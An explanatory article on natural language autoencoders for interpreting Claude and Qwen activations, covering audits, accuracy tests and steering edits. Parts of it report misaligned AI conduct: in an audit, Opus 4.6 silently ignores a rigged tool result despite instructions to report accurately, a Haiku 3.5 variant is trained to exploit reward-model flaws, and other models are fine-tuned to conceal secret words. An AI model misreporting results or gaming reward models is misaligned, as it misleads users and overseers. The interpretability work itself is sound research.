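They also counted how often the descriptions named each language in five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions named the language of the eventual answer well before the model wrote anything in it, and kept doing so, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random. However, the model had switched languages in all five transcripts. A comparison with English prompts that got English answers would show whether the model often encodes a foreign language without switching to it.

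There is evidence from another model that activations can contain information as subtle as a writer's first language. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used English essays by writers with nine native languages. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the native language from either the essay or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations. Qwen3-8B did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. The verbalizer may have done some of the inference, but the activations must have contained some information it could use.

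Because the references to Russian were so persistent and came so early, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. An English prompt translated from Russian would then come with a Russian answer, and the model could predict the answer's language only from traces of Russian in the prompt. Training would reward the model for detecting those traces, a spurious feature. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

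The discovery of the faulty training examples is much stronger evidence than the descriptions. The verbalizer is a language model that writes plausible text, and it may infer things that the model under study did not. Anthropic's NLAs typically start from early versions of Claude models, so the verbalizer may have learned the same association from the same faulty examples. Even a correct description, like a successful probe, would not show that the information about Russian changed the language of the answer. The faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA works, and the researchers might have found none. They also explain where the behaviour came from, because training on them directly rewards it.

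Even so, a very large training set contains many kinds of error, and finding one doesn't show how much it contributed to the language switching. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test this, and the diagnosis would be hard to doubt if the switching stopped.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also investigated why Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, even though its written calculations kept producing 24. They had suspected that the model had memorized problems with incorrect answers, and the descriptions again helped them trace the behaviour to training data.

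### A tool result that the model ignored

In the same audit, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

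The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the problem and later used this stored answer instead of the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and awareness of an error, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model detected the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this account with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how SAE latents contribute to a particular output. Latents for "ends with 91" were active throughout the original problem, before the model had called the tool. Both the stored answer and the tool's result contributed to the final answer, but the stored answer contributed more.

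This supports the arithmetic part of the account well, because it comes from a different tool that traces specific latents. The graphs are still estimates, so a direct test would be to ablate the "ends with 91" latents and see whether the model reports 492. The graphs also cover only the numbers, so they can't show whether the references to deception were accurate.

### Themes, details and repetition

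Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions are wrong by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and having another model compare each claim with the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate study from the summer of 2026, reports that in this test 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about details. For example, the NLA got the subject of a passage about Korean historical records right but named a source that the passage never mentions.

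When the researchers compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. The repeated mention of Russian therefore deserves more trust than an alleged quotation that appears once. But the descriptions are not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer writes them all and neighbouring activations have much in common. A systematic mistake would therefore also appear at several tokens.

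The reconstructor gives a weaker check. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify individual false claims.

These accuracy figures all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They don't cover claims about the model, such as the claim that it treated the user as Russian.

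Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can only check claims about the text, so this training may do little to correct claims about how the model reached its answer.

The researchers also tested whether NLA descriptions can identify the cause of an error. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The marked option was correct in the first 30 questions and wrong in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to work out from an NLA description whether the mark had influenced the model.

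The judge's accuracy improved only during the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better versions of the NLA didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered under other conditions. If so, replacing "vodka" with "champagne" provides information that no description of the activations could.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

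Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. If a verbalizer always wrote "Portuguese" when an activation encoded Russian, the reconstructor could learn to turn "Portuguese" back into the activation for Russian, and the loss would be as low as with the correct word. Paraphrasing the description or translating it into French would not reveal the mistake, because the new version would still name Portuguese.

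*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how far this can go, using NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One NLA began with Claude's usual guesses about each text. For another, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false.

| Guesses used at the start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE afterwards | True claims before | True claims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
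| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99 percent of its claims were false. One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly when told to make things up. In a separate run, an NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the reconstruction may therefore depend on a small, accurate part of the description, and the content of the rest may matter little.

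Reinforcement learning removes some falsehoods. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. Training provides no incentive to remove a false statement that varies with the activation, because it can help to distinguish them.

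Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, reports that descriptions become more informative during training, but in the Qwen experiment they became less accurate. A description can reveal more about a text while also adding more invented details. The Qwen experiment used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used for the same model. The Opus 4.6 NLA was much more accurate despite its lower FVE of 0.61, so a high FVE doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when comparing two NLAs.

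### Editing a description to change the output

Researchers can also test an NLA's description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the token at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that token. Taking the difference cancels any errors that the two reconstructions share.

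With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost in an imperfect reconstruction.

In this test, adding "mouse" to the description could simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this weakness. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd numbers more common, and worked better than adding a random direction. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's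 public interface.

The same procedure could test the language-switching diagnosis by changing "Russian" to "English" in the descriptions of the user's message, adding the resulting difference to the activations, and checking whether the model answers in English. A success would support the diagnosis, but such edits fail about half the time, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

### Trained on documents, used on conversations

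About 95 percent of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, the ordinary documents a language model first learns from. The rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. The language switching and the ignored tool result both happened in conversations with Opus 4.6. A verbalizer, like an SAE, may be less reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues preferred documents at the start of training because Claude may project its own ideas about how an assistant thinks when it guesses how a model processes a conversation. This is less likely with ordinary text, though they say they did not study it carefully. Reinforcement learning doesn't require these guesses, so conversations could have had more weight at that stage. The researchers gave conversations a weight of 50 percent in the NLAs they released for open models, but did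 not increase the weight for the Claude NLAs. They also measured the accuracy of claims on text resembling pretraining data, so the error rate may differ in conversations.

There is some evidence that NLAs work beyond their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. That version had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The NLA's training text did not include these documents, yet its descriptions sometimes included the study's name. An AI agent with access to the NLA could identify the root cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data, while an SAE trained on similarly general text did not reliably help. However, the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so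 its weights already held some knowledge of the study. Results also depended on the layer, and descriptions from NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models.

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers fine-tuned copies of a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, then applied the original model's verbalizer unchanged. It gave different answers on the same text for three copies with different secrets, so it can't have been guessing from the text alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave verbalizers the difference between the activations of such a copy and those of its original, and recovered the secret word for most copies. But a single planted secret may be much easier to find than a fault that arises in broad training.

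It is also impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made it easier to detect fabricated information that ran through a whole passage, as long as the stretch was no longer than the passage. But it made secret words harder to recover, because the clearest signs of them appeared at only a few tokens.

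### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the team now concentrates on work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, people may learn less from reading their output. Investigating unwanted behaviour also often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the context influenced it.

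One of Lindsey's examples is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. NLAs inspect activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using them first to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods that may require more resources.
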